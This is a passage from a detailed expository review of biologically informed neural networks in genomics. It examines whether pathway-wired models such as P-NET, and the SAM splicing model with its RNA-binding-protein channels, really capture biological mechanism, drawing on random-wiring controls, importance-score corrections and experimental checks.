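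P-NET gave the gene MDM4 a high score, and experiments in the original P-NET paper supported that gene's role in the disease. The experiments are better evidence than a match with published papers, but they support a claim about only one gene. The unit for MDM4 is in the network's lowest layer, directly above the gene's own three inputs, so a method without pathways might also have ranked MDM4 highly. The experiments do not test whether the pathway units above it represent the pathways they are named after.

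*Knowledge-primed neural networks enable biologically interpretable deep learning on single-cell sequencing data* (Fortelny and Bock, 2020) describes a network with finer wiring, in which each unit stands for one protein or gene and each connection for a regulatory relationship from a public database. In a cell, signals run from receptors on the surface, through signalling proteins, to transcription factors, which raise or lower the activity of genes. The network runs in the opposite direction, from gene activity to the state of the receptor, because gene activity is what researchers can measure in a single cell.

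A unit for a signalling protein computes its value from the genes that the protein influences, which reverses the direction of causation in the cell. At best, the unit estimates a cause from its effects, so even a perfect estimate would not reproduce the cell's mechanism.

In the main test, the network had to tell whether experimenters had stimulated a cell's T cell receptor, which certain immune cells use to detect foreign material. Fortelny and Bock measured success by the AUC, which here is the probability that the network ranks a randomly chosen stimulated cell above a randomly chosen unstimulated one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. The knowledge-primed network had a median AUC of 0.984. The best fully connected network had a median of 0.985 but used 151 times as many connections, and those with other numbers of layers had medians as low as 0.948. Much simpler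 methods, such as random forests, also predicted well, so high accuracy on this task is weak evidence about which wiring is right.

The methods did disagree about which molecules mattered. The knowledge-primed network picked out NF-κB and several MAP kinases, proteins with well-known roles in this response, and the simpler methods missed them. Fortelny and Bock point out that a protein's activity can change without any change in the activity of its own gene, so a method that ranks genes would not detect it. This is the strongest argument for pathway networks, because the wiring leads to conclusions that the input data do not contain directly. Those conclusions depend on the importance scores being trustworthy.

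### Importance scores that come from the wiring

In biological databases, a few genes and proteins have many connections and most have few. The well-connected ones, or *hubs*, tend to get high importance scores whatever the data. Fortelny and Bock showed this with a small artificial network in which unit A takes input from two units below it and unit B from eight. When they trained it on *control inputs*, artificial data in which every input predicts the answer equally well, B still got a higher importance score than A.

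To see why, suppose for simplicity that each lower unit passes on the same signal s, that all the weights start at w, and that units A and B output exactly what they receive. A then outputs 2ws and B outputs 8ws. The slope of the error with respect to the weight leaving a unit is proportional to that unit's output, so the weight leaving B changes four times as fast as the weight leaving A, and B soon dominates the prediction.

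The correction is to train the same network twice, once on the real data and once on the control inputs, and to compare the scores:

corrected importance = score on real data − score on control inputs

The difference shows how much more a unit matters than its position alone would suggest. For units at the very top of the network, the correction leaves no difference to interpret. ZAP70, a protein next to the T cell receptor in the network, had the highest possible score on both kinds of data because every signal had to pass through it.

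A further experiment by Fortelny and Bock gives reason not to judge a pathway network by whether its top units look familiar. They shuffled the network's connections at random and trained it again. Without the correction, the shuffled networks ranked known regulators of the T cell receptor about as highly as the real network did. Shuffling had left some of the original structure in place, and well-studied proteins tend to have many recorded connections, so they can rank highly even when the connections are wrong. After the correction, the real network was among those that ranked known regulators highest, and the shuffled networks that ranked them as highly were unusually similar to it.

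Esser-Skala and Fortelny found the same bias in P-NET. For their control inputs, they gave every gene in every metastatic sample a mutation and extra copies, and left every gene in the other samples normal. Some units still had far higher importance scores than others, consistently over 51 training runs. In a second control, they randomly assigned the labels "metastatic" and "primary" to patients. The network then did no better than chance on test data, with an AUC near 0.5, but the importance scores were about as large as before and correlated with the original scores at 0.48.

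P-NET divides each unit's score by a measure of its direct connections, but the scores still tracked the number of units that could reach that unit by any route, direct or indirect. When Esser-Skala and Fortelny subtracted the scores obtained with random labels from the original scores, the androgen receptor gene and MDM4 kept clearly positive values, while TP53 went negative. The androgen receptor is central to prostate cancer, so its high score is reassuring. TP53's negative score shows only that its original score was no higher than its position in the network would produce anyway, so the gene could still be relevant to the disease.

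Their most informative check compared four cancers: lung, breast, colorectal and prostate. Before correction, the importance scores for different cancers had correlations of 0.55 to 0.83, which would suggest that the four diseases spread by much the same mechanism. After correction, the correlations fell to between −0.02 and 0.47, so much of the apparent common mechanism had come from using the same wiring for all four cancers.

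### Scores that change with the starting weights

The *random seed*, an arbitrary number given to the computer, determines a network's starting weights. Esser-Skala and Fortelny trained P-NET 50 more times on the same data with different seeds. All the networks predicted about as well as the published one, and many units kept similar scores, but others did not. In the fifth and sixth layers, the top-scoring unit in the published network ranked only second in the repeats. Scores from DTox, a pathway network that predicts whether chemicals are toxic, were far less stable. They correlated at 0.98 between some pairs of runs but at −0.98 between others, which means the ranking was almost exactly reversed.

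The random seed has no biological meaning, so there is no biological reason to prefer one training run over another. Yet of the 25 biology-inspired models that Esser-Skala and Fortelny reviewed, only one had been trained repeatedly, and only DTox had been compared with shuffled labels.

Part of the instability comes from redundancy. In a simulated network of Fortelny and Bock, two hidden units had access to the same information. Their scores correlated at −0.79 across repeated runs, because when the network relied on one unit, it relied little on the other. With *dropout*, which switches off a random selection of units at each training step so that the network cannot depend on any single unit, the correlation rose to 0.99. In the T cell network, dropping 10% of units raised the typical correlation between runs from 0.737 to 0.912, while the median AUC fell only from 0.984 to 0.982.

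Stable scores are not necessarily correct. If a cell uses only one of two redundant routes, dropout will still consistently spread the credit over both. Dropout makes results reproducible by replacing an arbitrary choice with a fixed rule for sharing credit, but it adds no information about the cell.

In *Biologically Informed Deep Neural Networks for Multi-Omic Integration*, da Costa Avelar, Ou-Yang and colleagues (2025) trained 2,560 pathway networks on breast cancer data, with dropout rates from 0 to 90%. Dropout made the networks agree more but could reduce their performance. A unit's label does not specify which direction means "more active", so a high value can mean one thing in one run and the opposite in the next. The researchers therefore reversed a pathway's activity before averaging if it correlated negatively with that pathway's activity in a reference run.

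### Fifteen networks with random pathways

Corrected and repeated scores can show which units a network relies on, but not whether it needed the real pathways. Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025) examined that question across the field in *Sparsity is All You Need*. They listed 20 pathway-based models but compared only 15, because two lacked code and three lacked usable data. The 15 include P-NET but not DCell or the knowledge-primed networks.

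Their method starts from the mask, in which the entry aᵢⱼ is 1 if gene i belongs to pathway j and 0 otherwise. They reassigned the ones at random so that

a′₁ⱼ + a′₂ⱼ + … + a′ₙⱼ = a₁ⱼ + a₂ⱼ + … + aₙⱼ for every pathway j

where a′ᵢⱼ is the new entry. Every pathway keeps its number of genes, so the network keeps its number of connections, but the genes themselves are a random draw. For models that represent pathways as graphs or images, they randomised the links in the graph or the genes in the image.

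In the invented cell with genes A, B and C, random wiring could connect repair to any two of the three genes, and transport to any two, which makes nine possible wirings. One is the real wiring, and another swaps the genes of repair and transport. The swapped version is the same network with the two names exchanged, so it can predict equally well. Accuracy can therefore be evidence about how a network groups the genes, but not about the names of the groups.

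Caranzano and colleagues trained each version 20 times, each time on a random 80% of the samples, and tested it on the rest. They used the settings the original modellers recommended or, where there were none, settings tuned for the real pathways. If anything, these settings favoured the real pathways. The averages were as follows.

| Network | Measure | Samples | Real pathways | Random pathways |
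|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASNet | AUC | 464 | 0.600 | 0.608 |
| Cox-PASNet | C-index | 522 | 0.672 | 0.672 |
| MiNet | C-index | 523 | 0.650 | 0.652 |
| PathDNN | R² | 198,929 | 0.801 | 0.806 |
| MultiScaleNN | Accuracy | 4,788 | 0.660 | 0.659 |
| P-NET | AUC | 1,011 | 0.899 | 0.896 |
| PathCNN | AUC | 287 | 0.745 | 0.746 |
| PathGNN | AUC | 269 | 0.693 | 0.687 |
| MPVNN | C-index | 172 to 1,218 per cancer | 0.632 | 0.645 |
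| BINN | Accuracy | 197 | 0.944 | 0.958 |
| PINNet | AUC | 467 | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| DeepKEGG | AUC | 112 to 402 per cancer | 0.892 | 0.897 |
| AutoSurv | C-index | 1,058 | 0.734 | 0.732 |
| GraphPath | Accuracy | 1,013 | 0.867 | 0.878 |
| Pathformer | F1 | 247 | 0.609 | 0.614 |

The C-index is the share of pairs of patients whose survival times the model puts in the right order, R² is the share of variation the model explains, and F1 is a score lowered by both missed cases and false alarms. No network did significantly better with its real pathways than with random ones, and three (MPVNN, DeepKEGG and PathDNN) did significantly worse.

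Those three wins are small and don't show that random wiring is generally better. Most of DeepKEGG's difference comes from bladder cancer, one of six cancers in the comparison. MPVNN, which models a single signalling pathway, was tested on ten cancers. Random wiring scored higher in six, real wiring in three, and they tied in one. Real wiring had its largest lead in liver cancer (0.710 against 0.598), and random wiring had its largest in colorectal cancer (0.746 against 0.651). For ovarian cancer the scores were 0.504 and 0.480, so neither version could predict survival, and the comparison can't show which wiring is better.

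The ties don't necessarily show that pathway wiring has no benefit, because a noisy comparison can miss a small one. PASNet's AUC varied by about 0.067 from run to run. If the runs were independent, the average of 20 would be uncertain by 0.067/√20, or about 0.015, and the difference between two such averages by about 0.021. The comparison could therefore miss a real benefit of 0.02 or 0.03. Cox-PASNet's runs varied by only 0.002 and the two averages were identical, so any undetected benefit there would have to be small.

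Some of these networks also have connections between pathways. When Caranzano and colleagues randomised both kinds of connection, the random versions averaged slightly below the real ones in P-NET (0.892 against 0.899), BINN (0.937 against 0.944) and Pathformer (0.587 against 0.609). None of these differences was significant, and in GraphPath, random links between pathways did slightly better than real ones. If real wiring helps, the benefit may be more likely to come from the hierarchy of pathways than from the lists of genes.

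PINNet's tie is the least informative in the table because the network has a fully connected route parallel to its pathway layer. This route uses all the genes, including those in no pathway. The network can therefore make predictions without the pathway layer, so scrambling that layer need not affect accuracy.

A single unusual randomisation could have distorted the results, so Caranzano and colleagues made 30 randomisations for five of the quicker models and ran each 20 times. The one used in the main comparison was typical. Having many random wirings also makes it possible to test the real one. If the real wiring is no better than the random ones, it has a 1 in 31 chance (about 3%) of beating all 30.

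### Why random pathways can work

The title *Sparsity is All You Need* refers to a possible explanation for the benefit of pathways. Any mask, real or random, removes most of a network's connections, which leaves fewer weights to fit to chance patterns. The main comparison shows that the real pathways were unnecessary, but it cannot show by itself that sparsity helped, because both versions of each network were equally sparse.

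Caranzano and colleagues therefore varied the sparsity of five models, removing between 60% and 99% of the possible connections at random. Networks wired from pathway databases typically lack 97% to 99% of them. In BINN and DeepKEGG, another level of sparsity predicted significantly better than the pathways' level, and in the other three models the pathways' level was about as good as the best. So the models don't seem to owe their success to an ideal level of sparsity that evolved in real pathways. The comparison is slightly biased toward the best level, because the researchers, according to their description, chose that level using the same test data on which they compared it.

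Correlation between genes probably also contributes. Suppose that aggressive tumours raise the activity of thousands of genes together, so that the activity of gene i is

xᵢ = p + eᵢ

where p is the tumour's aggressiveness and eᵢ is independent noise with variance v. The average of n such genes equals p plus noise with variance v/n, whichever n genes they are. A PASNet pathway has about 49 genes on average, so a unit could cut the noise variance to a forty-ninth with the real 49 genes or with any other 49. Real genes form groups and don't all follow one signal, but the more they move together, the less it matters which ones a unit receives.

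Caranzano and colleagues tested whether a few highly predictive genes accounted for all of the networks' accuracy and hid the contribution of the pathways. They removed the most predictive genes in stages and compared the versions with real and random pathways again after each stage. Accuracy fell, but the two versions still performed alike.

### Do real pathways at least give better explanations?

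Many people would accept a tie in accuracy if real pathways made a network's predictions easier to understand. Caranzano and colleagues compared the importance of genes and other input features in four pairs of networks, with one network in each pair wired by real pathways and the other at random. In PINNet, genes with known links to Alzheimer's disease had significantly higher scores than other genes, whether the pathways were real or random. Of DeepKEGG's top 100 features, 21 had known links to tumours when the pathways were real and 20 when they were random. The feature rankings from the two versions correlated at 0.56 for BINN and 0.4 for PASNet.

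The first two results undermine the common argument that pathway networks must have captured the biology because they recover known disease genes. Networks with scrambled pathways also recover these genes. The data evidently contain the link between the genes and the disease, and a network can learn it without correct information about which pathway a gene belongs to.

The two correlations are harder to interpret. Caranzano and colleagues describe 0.4 as moderate to strong agreement, but that means one ranking accounts for only 16% of the variation in the other. Both correlations should be compared with the correlation between rankings from two networks that have the same real pathways but start from different seeds. If that baseline is 0.5, random wiring has changed the rankings very little, whereas a baseline of 0.9 would mean it has changed them a great deal. Either is possible, given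 how much seeds matter in DTox.

All four comparisons cover only inputs such as genes. Real pathway units cannot be meaningfully compared with random ones, because a random list of genes has no biological identity. Caranzano and colleagues therefore left out PathCNN, whose published explanations name whole pathways. The study gives good reason to doubt that real pathways improve the ranking of genes, but it leaves open whether the ranking of pathways means anything.

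### What a tie does to the argument

If random pathways predict as well as real ones, the likelihood ratio is close to one, so high accuracy is not evidence for or against the wiring being right. The pathways in Reactome and similar databases rest on laboratory experiments with enzymes, mutants and binding proteins, and no result about cancer prediction weakens that evidence. The repair genes in the invented cell would still repair DNA even if a network predicted growth just as well with those genes scattered among other units.

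Defenders of pathway networks can offer several replies, most of which Caranzano and colleagues suggest themselves. One is that the databases are incomplete. Missing genes can't explain the tie in most of these models, because the real and random versions used nearly the same genes, so both would have suffered. Genes left out of a pathway or wrongly assigned to one are a better explanation, since those errors would harm only the networks wired by real pathways. Another reply is that databases describe pathways as fixed, while real ones change with the type of cell, its surroundings and the disease, so a network wired from a general-purpose diagram might gain little from it in a particular tumour.

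Small samples are a less convincing excuse. Most of the 15 networks had between about 200 and 1,200 samples, which makes it hard to detect modest differences. But prior knowledge should help most when data are scarce, so these are the conditions in which real pathways ought to have had their best chance. PathDNN had nearly 200,000 samples, and it did slightly better with random pathways. (Each of its samples pairs cancer cells with a drug, so the number of different cell lines is much smaller.)

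The replies about databases may well be correct, but they don't support the argument from prediction, which assumes that the network's wiring follows the organism's. If the databases are too incomplete or too static for real pathways to outperform random ones, that assumption is doubtful for these networks, and their accuracy must come from something else.

A network that clearly does worse when its wiring is scrambled would be a better answer, and there is some evidence that such networks exist. Shuffled versions of Fortelny and Bock's T cell network generally predicted less accurately than the original, and misplacing the ribosomes in DCell made it fail. Both networks differ from most of the 15 in ways that might explain the contrast. The T cell network uses individual regulatory links instead of lists of genes. DCell learns from yeast strains with particular genes deleted, so its inputs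 don't rise and fall together as gene activities in a tumour do. To predict the effect of a pair of deletions absent from its training data, it has to generalise from other pairs, and good groupings of genes should help with that. Caranzano and colleagues propose looking for a benefit in simple organisms such as bacteria, and yeast is at least simpler than humans.

Future controls could also be stricter. The randomisation of Caranzano and colleagues keeps the number of genes in each pathway but not the number of pathways for each gene, so a gene that belongs to 50 pathways no longer has unusually many connections. If the real wiring outperforms this control, it might do so because it gives some genes more routes to the output, rather than because it groups the right genes together. Keeping both numbers fixed would separate the two explanations. Researchers face the same choice about what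 to keep fixed when they scramble the wiring diagram of a fly's brain. If the real wiring outperformed the stricter control, that would be good evidence that the grouping of genes is right. Showing that DCell's repair bank tracks DNA repair would still require measuring repair in the yeast.

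## Splicing models with a channel for each RNA-binding protein

Biologists can measure where a protein attaches to RNA inside cells, so they can check a model with a separate channel for each RNA-binding protein in ways that would be hard with DCell's repair bank. Gupta and colleagues checked their RNA splicing model by comparing its channels with three kinds of experimental data not used to train it.

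To use a gene, a human cell first copies it into RNA. *Splicing* removes segments called *introns* from the copy and joins the remaining segments, called *exons*. The splicing machinery has to find the *splice sites* at the two ends of each intron, the 5′ site where the intron starts and the 3′ site where it ends. Each kind of site has a typical short sequence, or *motif*, but human RNA also contains many matching sequences that cells never cut. RNA-binding proteins help distinguish the real sites from these decoys. A protein that binds near a site may attract the splicing machinery or keep it away.

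### From sequence to marks to splice sites

The Sparse Adjusted Motif model, or SAM, has three modules. One of them, a splice-site detector, reads 9 letters of RNA around each possible 5′ site and 23 around each possible 3′ site. It is a poor predictor by itself, with a *top-k accuracy* of 26.5% for 5′ sites and 23.5% for 3′ sites. (If the test genes contain 1,000 real sites, top-k accuracy is the share of the model's 1,000 highest-scoring positions that are real.) SAM mainly uses the detector to shortlist possible sites. The shortlist includes about 99% of the real sites and excludes about 98% of all positions.

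The motif module contains the 79 protein channels. In the basic version, each channel uses *fixed motifs*, which are tables of how much each letter contributes to binding at each of about 11 positions. The tables come from RNA Bind-n-Seq experiments, in which researchers mix a protein with many short pieces of RNA in a test tube and sequence the pieces that stick to it. Each channel scores every position in a gene, keeps only its highest scores, called its *marks*, and sets the rest to zero.

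The aggregator predicts the splice sites from the marks and the shortlist. It estimates how much each mark matters given the other marks within about 200 letters, then uses a long-range network to match up the ends of exons and introns. It can strengthen or weaken a mark but cannot add one, and it cannot choose a splice site that is missing from the shortlist.

This structure lets researchers trace a prediction to particular proteins. One exon of the gene DNAH14 has splice sites too weak for the detector to recognise, yet SAM predicts both correctly. Gupta and colleagues deleted marks from the model and found that the prediction depended mainly on the exon's marks for two proteins, RBM41 and TRA2A. If the marks really represent those proteins, this is a specific claim about what happens in a cell.

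### How much information the marks can carry

The marks might represent something else, because the aggregator could use them to rebuild the RNA sequence and ignore the proteins. To limit this form of leakage, Gupta and colleagues cap H/L, the information that the marks can carry per letter of RNA:

H/L ≤ M[H(B(δ)) + δη]

With M = 79 channels, each marking a fraction δ = 0.0018 of positions, and η = 2.8 bits in the strength of each mark, the terms are

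H(B(δ)) = −0.0018 log₂ 0.0018 − 0.9982 log₂ 0.9982 ≈ 0.0190

δη = 0.0018 × 2.8 ≈ 0.0050

H/L ≤ 79 × (0.0190 + 0.0050) ≈ 1.90 bits

The 1.90 bits are just under the limit of 1.91 that Gupta and colleagues set. About 1.5 bits come from where the marks are, and 0.4 from how strong they are. Although each channel is nearly empty, the 79 channels together can have about one mark for every seven letters.

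The true figure should be lower than the bound, which assumes that the channels are independent and that each uses its full allowance, but channels for similar proteins often mark the same places. The attempt to rebuild the sequence used a model with a bound of 1.79 bits and got 59% of the letters right, which Gupta and colleagues estimate corresponds to 1.16 bits. This estimate is a minimum, since a better network might recover more.

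But the aggregator doesn't need the whole sequence to predict splicing without relying on protein binding. If one letter in 2,000 is a splice site, a complete list of the sites takes only about 0.006 bits per letter. The marks could therefore carry strong hints about where the exons are, unrelated to any protein, while using a tiny fraction of the information the bound allows. The bound usefully rules out a perfect copy of the sequence, but marks that satisfy it could still represent something other than binding.

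Training reaches the required sparsity gradually. At first the channels can mark up to 75% of positions, and this limit falls by a quarter each time the model's accuracy on a separate set of genes reaches a target, about 21 times in all. The method comes from *SPARLING* (Gupta, Bastani and Solar-Lezama, 2023), which also proves that, under certain assumptions, a network can identify sparse, local intermediate variables exactly, just by reducing the error of its final predictions. For systems that meet those assumptions, inferring mechanism from prediction is sound. Splicing may not meet them, because some proteins bind cooperatively, and a distant stretch of sequence can hide a binding site when the RNA folds.

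### Motifs that training may adjust

A protein may not bind in a cell exactly as it does in a test tube. Gupta and colleagues therefore built a second version of the motif module, in which training on splicing can change which sites get marks. To keep each channel tied to its protein, they let the *adjusted motif* choose only among sites that the fixed motif already ranks highly:

1. The fixed motif scores every position and keeps twice as many sites as the channel may finally mark.
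2. A small convolutional network reads the 21 letters around each of these sites and raises or lowers its score.
3. The channel keeps the better half.

In 100,000 letters of RNA, for example, the model uses the fixed motif to select the 360 top-ranked sites, then uses the adjusted motif to mark 180 of them. The TRA2A channel therefore cannot mark a site that its fixed motif ranks below 360th.

The adjusted motifs still predicted the original test-tube data about as well as the fixed ones (0.11% better on average over five runs), so they still roughly matched their proteins' binding preferences. Sites selected only by the adjusted motif also differed systematically in sequence from those selected only by the fixed motif. A simple classifier given only the letters at each position distinguished the two groups with an average accuracy of 90%.

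With a quick form of training, adjusting the motifs raised the model's top-k accuracy on splicing from 65.3% to 78.6%. Slower, standard training raised the figure for fixed motifs only to 67.2%. The extra flexibility of the 21-letter network does not explain the gain. Gupta and colleagues trained the same kind of network on the test-tube data and then froze it. It predicted those data 1.76% better than the fixed motifs did, but its accuracy on splicing under quick training was only 64.1%.

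So training on splicing added something to the motifs that the test-tube data did not contain. It may be how the proteins bind in cells, or any other feature of the sequence that helps to predict splice sites. The extra 13 points of accuracy could come from either. Higher accuracy can also come with worse motifs. When they replaced the aggregator with a convolutional network like those in models without biological parts, the predictions of splice sites improved but the motifs got worse.

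### Swapping modules between models

Because the adjusted motifs and their aggregator train together, a channel could start to mark sequences that matter for reasons unrelated to its protein, and the aggregator would learn to treat those marks accordingly. Gupta and colleagues tested for this by giving the adjusted motifs' marks to an aggregator that had trained only with fixed motifs. The strengths of the two sets of marks may be on different scales, so the researchers first set every mark to 1 and retrained the aggregator on the fixed motifs' marks in that form.

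Accuracy rose from about 68% to about 71%. The aggregator had not been trained on adjusted motifs, so it could not have learned a code specific to them. But the adjusted marks could improve its accuracy without predicting binding any better. For example, if the aggregator has learned to treat TRA2A marks as a sign of an exon, an adjusted channel could help by dropping TRA2A sites in sequences that don't look like exons, whether or not the protein binds there.

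The swap also reproduces only part of the gain. Adjusted motifs with their own aggregator reached 78.6% even under quick training, and removing the strengths of the marks lowered their score by only 1.2 to 2.9 points. Most of the remaining advantage over 71% must depend on an aggregator that has trained with adjusted marks. That aggregator may have adapted to more accurate marks or learned some private code.

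### Binding sites measured in cells

A more direct check, which a model with the wrong parts would probably fail, is to compare the marks with measurements of an intermediate step, the binding of proteins to RNA. In eCLIP, researchers fix proteins to the RNA they are touching inside cells, pull out one protein with an antibody, and sequence the RNA that comes with it. eCLIP data existed for 18 of the 79 proteins. For each, Gupta and colleagues counted how often the channel's marks fell in the measured binding regions and in control regions, made by moving the binding regions to random places in the same RNA. They gave the fixed and adjusted motifs equal numbers of marks, and analysed exons and introns separately because eCLIP detects binding in exons more readily.

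To find out how much improvement was possible, they also trained channels of the same design directly on eCLIP data. They could then express the benefit of adjusted motifs as

share of possible gain = (adjusted − fixed) / (trained on eCLIP − fixed)

The share was about 50% in exons and 10% in introns. This is the best evidence that SAM learned something real about binding, because it learned from splice sites alone. If the adjusted motifs had picked up only features unrelated to proteins, their marks should not have moved closer to the measured binding sites.

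The evidence is much weaker in introns, where many proteins act on splicing, and 61 of the channels have had no such test. The ceiling is also uncertain, since channels trained on eCLIP may learn quirks of the technique as well as binding. These channels matched the measured binding sites best but made splicing predictions worse, perhaps because proteins bind in many places without affecting splicing. A model that used them for the 18 proteins had an accuracy of 50.3%, compared with 56.8% for one that used the same proteins' fixed motifs.

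### Reporter genes and missing proteins

The marks should also identify sites that affect splicing. Gupta and colleagues tested this with data from a *reporter assay*, an experiment on artificial genes. Each gene had a random segment of sequence between two alternative splice sites, and the cell's choice of site determined whether the segment ended up in an exon or an intron. They first used the fixed motifs to estimate which splice site each protein tends to promote. They then compared segments marked only by the adjusted motif with segments marked only by the fixed one. If the adjusted motif is better, the segments that only it marked should show the protein's usual effect more strongly.

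On average, the adjusted motifs had the expected advantage over the fixed motifs at both 5′ sites (p < 0.05) and 3′ sites (p < 0.0001). The frozen networks trained on test-tube data had no such advantage, and differed from the fixed motifs in the expected direction for only 46% of proteins at 5′ sites and 41% at 3′ sites. Random segments have no evolutionary history, so the result can't come from features that accompany exons in the genome, such as protein-coding sequence. The sequences that score highly under the adjusted motifs do influence splicing, but the assay does not show which protein is responsible.

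Researchers can test a protein's effect on splicing with a *knockdown*, in which they greatly reduce the amount of that protein in a cell and measure the change in ψ, the proportion of RNA copies that include a given exon. Gupta and colleagues imitated this by setting all the marks in one channel to zero without retraining the model. They then compared the predicted change in ψ with the measured one. The model did better than chance at predicting both the direction of the change and whether it was larger than the median. It did better with adjusted motifs than with fixed ones.

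This perturbation test checks more directly than the others whether a channel represents the protein it is named after. If a channel had nothing to do with its protein, deleting its marks should not predict the effects of losing that protein. Some disagreement between the predictions and the knockdown results is inevitable, because a knockdown leaves some of the protein behind and cells often compensate by changing the amounts of other proteins. SAM also trained mostly on exons that cells nearly always include, while a knockdown is informative about exons that they sometimes skip. Still, "better than chance" is a low standard for a claim about mechanism, and a channel for a closely related protein might meet it too.

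Gupta and colleagues also checked whether the proteins had the effects biologists would expect from their families. SR proteins that bind inside an exon generally promote its inclusion, while hnRNP proteins that bind there generally oppose it. In SAM, 7 of 8 SR and related proteins had a positive effect, and the exception, SRSF10, is known to repress splicing in some cases. Agreement was modest for the 15 hnRNP proteins, of which 9 had a negative effect, 3 a positive one and 3 a mixture. The model with fixed motifs gave similar results, so this check supports the general design rather than the adjustments to the motifs.

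### The labelled protein or its relative

Many RNA-binding proteins belong to families whose members prefer nearly the same sequences. Gupta and colleagues suggest that when training adjusts one protein's motif, the channel may therefore shift towards the motif of a related protein that matters more for splicing. They also suggest that a channel might learn a composite motif for several family members, or its own protein's preferences when that protein is chemically modified or acts with a partner.

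Restricting adjusted motifs to the fixed motif's top sites offers little protection here, because a close relative's best sites are likely to be among them. For example, *SeqMaestro* (2026), which describes a newer method for interpreting such models, used ten known motifs as its standard for comparison. They were chosen to predict how the protein PTBP1 regulates exons, and they included the motifs of PTBP2 and PTBP3. All three proteins prefer RNA rich in the letters C and U, so such a pattern alone can't identify the protein.

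SAM's other tests also leave open whether a channel represents its named protein or that protein's whole family. The module swap depends only on the marks, and the reporter assay depends only on the sequence. An eCLIP experiment isolates a named protein, but its relatives may bind at the same places. A stricter test would compare each channel with eCLIP data for every member of the family and check whether the named protein matched best. Knocking down the relatives one at a time and then together would also help. Until someone runs such tests, it is safer to treat each channel as representing a family.

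### Predictors without protein channels

SAM is far from the most accurate model of splicing. SpliceAI, a convolutional network from 2019, reads up to 10,000 letters around each position and has no parts that represent proteins. Its top-k accuracy is 95%, according to *Detecting and understanding meaningful cancerous mutations based on computational models*. Gupta and colleagues tested SAM on a little under half of the same test genes, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but the gap is too large for this to change which model is more accurate.

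To test whether SpliceAI had learned to recognize the binding sites on its own, Gupta and colleagues changed letters in the RNA and measured the effect on its predictions. Changes at splice sites affected the predictions more than changes elsewhere, but changes at the binding sites predicted from test-tube data did not. They conclude that SpliceAI relies on other features, which may or may not correspond to RNA-binding proteins. Changes at the binding sites did affect SAM's predictions, but that was almost guaranteed, since SAM's information about the surrounding sequence has to pass through the protein channels.

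The result is an average over many predicted sites, and proteins probably don't bind a good number of them in real cells, so SpliceAI may still respond to some genuine ones. Its responses are at least reproducible. *OpenSpliceAI provides an efficient modular implementation of SpliceAI enabling easy retraining* compares SpliceAI with a retrained copy at 200 splice sites, and the effects of mutations in the two networks had a median correlation of 0.857. But two networks with the same architecture could easily make similar predictions that don't match what happens in the cell.

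SpliceAI is more accurate than SAM, probably because SAM is missing something, since cells contain many more than 79 RNA-binding proteins, and because SpliceAI also uses clues that the splicing machinery does not. Its higher accuracy is therefore not a good reason to prefer its inner workings as an account of mechanism. Every model did much worse on exons that evolved recently and occur in humans but not in other mammals, but SAM did moderately better on them than the others. This hints that part of SpliceAI's advantage depends on features that long-established exons share and new ones lack.

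Newer models have expanded what can be predicted more than they have improved accuracy on splicing. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind model that reads a million letters of DNA and predicts gene activity, splicing and much else. It led on six of seven tests of predicting whether a mutation disrupts splicing. On the seventh, which used artificial genes, it scored 0.51, against 0.54 for Pangolin, an older model, and 0.49 for SpliceAI, where 1 is perfect. When Avsec and colleagues mutated the letters in and around one exon, AlphaGenome responded to recognisable splicing motifs. A model without protein channels can therefore detect some of the same sequences as models that have them, but no part of it links those sequences to a particular protein.

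In two other comparisons, SpliceAI did as well as or better than AlphaGenome. *BEND 2.0* (Bjerregaard, Antoniadis and colleagues, 2026) used measurements of 590,104 mutations in 466 genes. SpliceAI's predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.674 and AlphaGenome's at 0.650. *Benchmarking in silico predictors of deep intronic variant pathogenicity* covers mutations deep inside introns that cause inherited eye disease. SpliceAI had an AUC of 0.917, Pangolin 0.916 and AlphaGenome 0.902, but this comparison included only 36 harmful mutations, too few for the differences to be meaningful.

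Bjerregaard and colleagues also tested something closer to mechanism. If two mutations separately change splicing by Δy₁ and Δy₂, and together by Δy₁₊₂, their interaction is

I = Δy₁₊₂ − (Δy₁ + Δy₂)

Interactions matter because the proteins that control splicing work together, so the effect of losing one binding site can depend on the others. A general DNA model called NTv3 predicted the effects of single mutations with a correlation of 0.409 and those of double mutations with a correlation of 0.500, but its correlation for the interactions was only 0.046. Models with built-in splicing outputs showed the same pattern. Measurement noise explains part of the low correlation, since repeated measurements of the interactions correlated at only 0.171. But when Bjerregaard and colleagues removed the predicted interactions and added the two single effects instead, NTv3's score for double mutations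 fell only from 0.500 to 0.493. A model can therefore predict the effects of double mutations fairly well with almost no ability to predict interactions. None of the models in this comparison had named protein channels, so it remains unknown whether such channels would help.

### Motifs that can be read from the network

Another way to match a network's parts to proteins is to force each part to learn a single motif and identify the protein afterwards. *A Mechanistically Interpretable Neural Network for Regulatory Genomics* (Tseng, Eraslan and colleagues, 2024) does this with ARGMINN, a network that predicts where proteins bind to DNA or which stretches of DNA are open to them. ARGMINN does not model splicing, but it has the same leakage problem.

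The first layer of ARGMINN is a set of 8 or 20 *filters*, sliding grids of weights that each respond to a particular sequence. In an ordinary convolutional network, one motif is often spread over several filters and layers. ARGMINN discourages this with a penalty. Wherever filter a responds most strongly, any other filter b that responds nearby adds a cost of roughly

(response of b) × (size of a's weights in the overlap) × (size of b's weights in the overlap)

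The penalty is zero if b does not respond or if the two filters use different letters, but it is large if both filters learn the same motif. Two filters can still each learn half of a long motif, because the halves do not overlap. Another penalty pushes unnecessary weights towards zero. The later layers model how the motifs combine, and each of them uses the original filter responses, so researchers can trace a prediction to particular places in the DNA.

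Tseng and colleagues tested the design on artificial DNA in which they had planted the motifs. ARGMINN found every motif exactly once and no false ones, while an ordinary convolutional network of similar size found one to six false motifs per dataset. ARGMINN was also more accurate on all six artificial datasets. On real data, it still found the known motifs more cleanly but was usually slightly less accurate. For the protein CTCF, for example, it classified 76.9% of sequences correctly, compared with 77.5% for the ordinary network.

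A match with a known motif is better evidence in ARGMINN than in SAM, because ARGMINN's filters are not labeled in advance and could have matched no known motif. But the standard for real data was rather lenient, since Tseng and colleagues pooled the closest matches from all the methods they compared and kept those with support in the literature. The matches also often identify a family of proteins rather than one member, so the problem of telling related proteins apart remains.

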